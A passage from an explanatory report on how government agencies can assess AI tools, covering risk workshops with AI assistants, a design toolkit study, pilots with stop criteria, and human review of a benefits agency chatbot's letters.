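| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
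| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

The teams with AI produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot, but only 20% more risks. The raters judged those risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe, but no more original. Govers and colleagues report 22% more ideas for the kidney system, although their counts imply 41%. Most ratings for that system didn't differ significantly, but the teams with AI found more distinctive risks and more effective ways to reduce risks.

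The experiment compared only three teams with AI against three without for the chatbot, and two against two for the kidney system, so one unusually talkative team could affect the counts a good deal. The raters judged whether risks sounded plausible, not whether they occurred. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models might help more with specialist subjects.

The assistant may also make people too comfortable. Chatbot teams that used it felt more confident about assessing risk and less anxious, and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. One participant said people became less critical of the assistant's suggestions under time pressure. The risks people identified themselves tended to be broader and longer-term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could do. Participants generally preferred to think of their own ideas first and then have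 the AI organize them, which seems a sensible approach for assessors too.

The other experiment tested a set of cards and diagrams for designers who are still deciding what an AI product should do. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked 30 designers to watch videos of an early version and rate it. The designers gave it 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness but 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Many disliked having to leave their usual design software, so the researchers moved the toolkit into that software. They also removed its numerical scores.

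Twelve designers then used the new version of the toolkit for about 45 minutes to design an AI product for students or city residents. It described eight things AI can do, such as forecasting, and had 24 cards linking values to possible harms. One designer had planned an assistant that suggested breaks when it detected stress. After putting the "autonomy" card next to another card, the designer noticed that the feature took a choice away from students and restructured the whole idea.

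Designers who saw harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who saw them later. But Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues didn't assign the timing at random or include a group without the toolkit. Neither average is possible for twelve or fewer people who each made a whole number of revisions, so the researchers may have made an error or calculated the averages another way.

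Neither experiment tested an office assistant with no stated purpose, and even the chatbot companion had a defined job. But a workshop takes little staff time. Five people who each spent an hour and three-quarters on the benefits agency's chatbot would use less than nine hours in total. If one of them realized that caseworkers might ask it about eligibility, the agency could add that use to its list before anyone tried it.

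### Pilots with a measure of harm and someone who can stop them

A pilot can reveal uses that nobody thought of in a workshop. To work as an assessment, it needs a stated measure of harm, an end date and a named person who can stop it.

The DTA's impact assessment guidance covers part of this, suggesting that agencies record who can switch a system off in normal conditions and who can stop it immediately to prevent harm. It also recommends dividing these responsibilities among several officials where feasible. At the benefits agency, the head of claims shouldn't be the only person who can end a pilot that might clear the backlog.

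Australian agencies can skip the policy for early experiments, but only if these don't risk harming anyone, create or worsen privacy or security risks, or commit the agency to going ahead. This is stricter than the US exemption for limited pilots, which can affect real cases.

Pilots of general-purpose tools often report benefits more prominently than harm. More than 7,600 Australian government employees tried Copilot from January to June 2024. According to Public Spectrum's *DTA on advancing generative AI data trial*, 77% were satisfied, 69% finished tasks faster and 61% reported better work. These answers help show whether staff like a tool, but not whether the public received wrong information. According to the *AI transparency statement* of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the trial ended on time, but the agency kept Copilot available to its own staff. *The People Factor* (2025)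 credits Assist, a tool for British government communicators, with saving thousands of hours since its pilot began in 2023.

The benefits agency could measure harm in its three-month pilot of 1,500 letters. With the error rate and checking assumed earlier, nine faulty letters would get past the first caseworker. A second caseworker could check every letter before it goes out, which would take 75 hours and catch about six of the nine. The agency might agree beforehand to stop if the second check finds more than ten faulty letters. With twice the assumed error rate, the second check would find about 13, so the chatbot would probably exceed that limit.

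That is worth accepting to avoid a full launch that would send out 60 faulty letters a month. But the result applies only to letters, and perhaps only to caseworkers who know that someone is checking their work. If caseworkers start using the chatbot to interpret medical evidence after the pilot, the agency will have learned nothing about that use.

Supporting experiments also costs money. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said at a conference in October 2026 that staff often propose more AI experiments than her team can support, as Will reports. An official at the National Institutes of Health said AI had helped the agency reach the point of failure within days instead of months. The agency had used AI mainly for personal productivity a year earlier, but now concentrated on applications built for a particular purpose, which are also easier to assess.

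### Monitoring and human review after deployment

The last option is to let staff use a tool, watch what happens and have people check its work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers treating an agent like an apprentice, whose employer gathers evidence of competence over time. Unlike an apprentice, an AI system can't be held responsible for its mistakes, so someone at the organization has to be.

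Human review is popular partly because it sounds reassuring. Pan and colleagues found that Australian social services agencies routinely promised that people would make the final decisions, but generally gave little detail about how the review worked. In the United States, VA officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also reports that, according to a congresswoman, some VA employees had seen claims technology produce incorrect information. Reviewers can correct such mistakes only if they have enough time to find them.

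Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, doubts that agencies have that time. At the same October conference, he called keeping a person in the loop "untenable", because cuts had left the department without enough staff or contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. He would let them run alone only with minimal access and a limited role, under a good risk management framework, and on well-analysed networks with a protected zone and continuous monitoring.

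Officials at other agencies described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping a human in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun. Bill Watkins said the National Nuclear Security Administration used only specific models and monitored them continuously so that it could trust their output. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers which tools to use and how not to use them.

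Rojas's conditions are sensible for security. Network monitoring could catch an agent opening files it shouldn't, and limited access would reduce the damage. But a chatbot can send a claimant the wrong decision without doing anything unusual on the network, so the benefits agency would still need someone to check its letters against the claimants' files.

Monitoring also requires a way to identify the AI's work, which VA lacked for its chat tools. In 2025, its patient safety centre asked to add AI to the list of causes in the incident reporting system. After the inspectors' warning, it planned to include the category in a future update. The category should help only when the person reporting an incident knows AI played a part.

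Staff could do some of the checking in the time a tool saves them. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. If the benefits agency's 25 caseworkers saved as much, they would gain about 217 hours a month, which isn't quite enough to check every letter.

The agency could check fewer letters instead. Suppose that it refuses a benefit in 1,000 of its 5,000 monthly letters and that the error rate is the same for all letters.

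| Letters checked | Hours a month | Faulty letters sent | Faulty refusals sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 250 | 30 | 6 |
| A random half | 125 | 65 | 13 |
| Refusals only | 50 | 86 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Checking only the refusals protects wrongly refused people as well as checking every letter, and takes a fifth of the time. But it lets through more letters that wrongly award money, which the agency may later ask claimants to repay. An agency short of staff could reasonably accept that trade if it is generous about repayments. However, the agency can decide which letters to check first only because it knows what the chatbot is writing.
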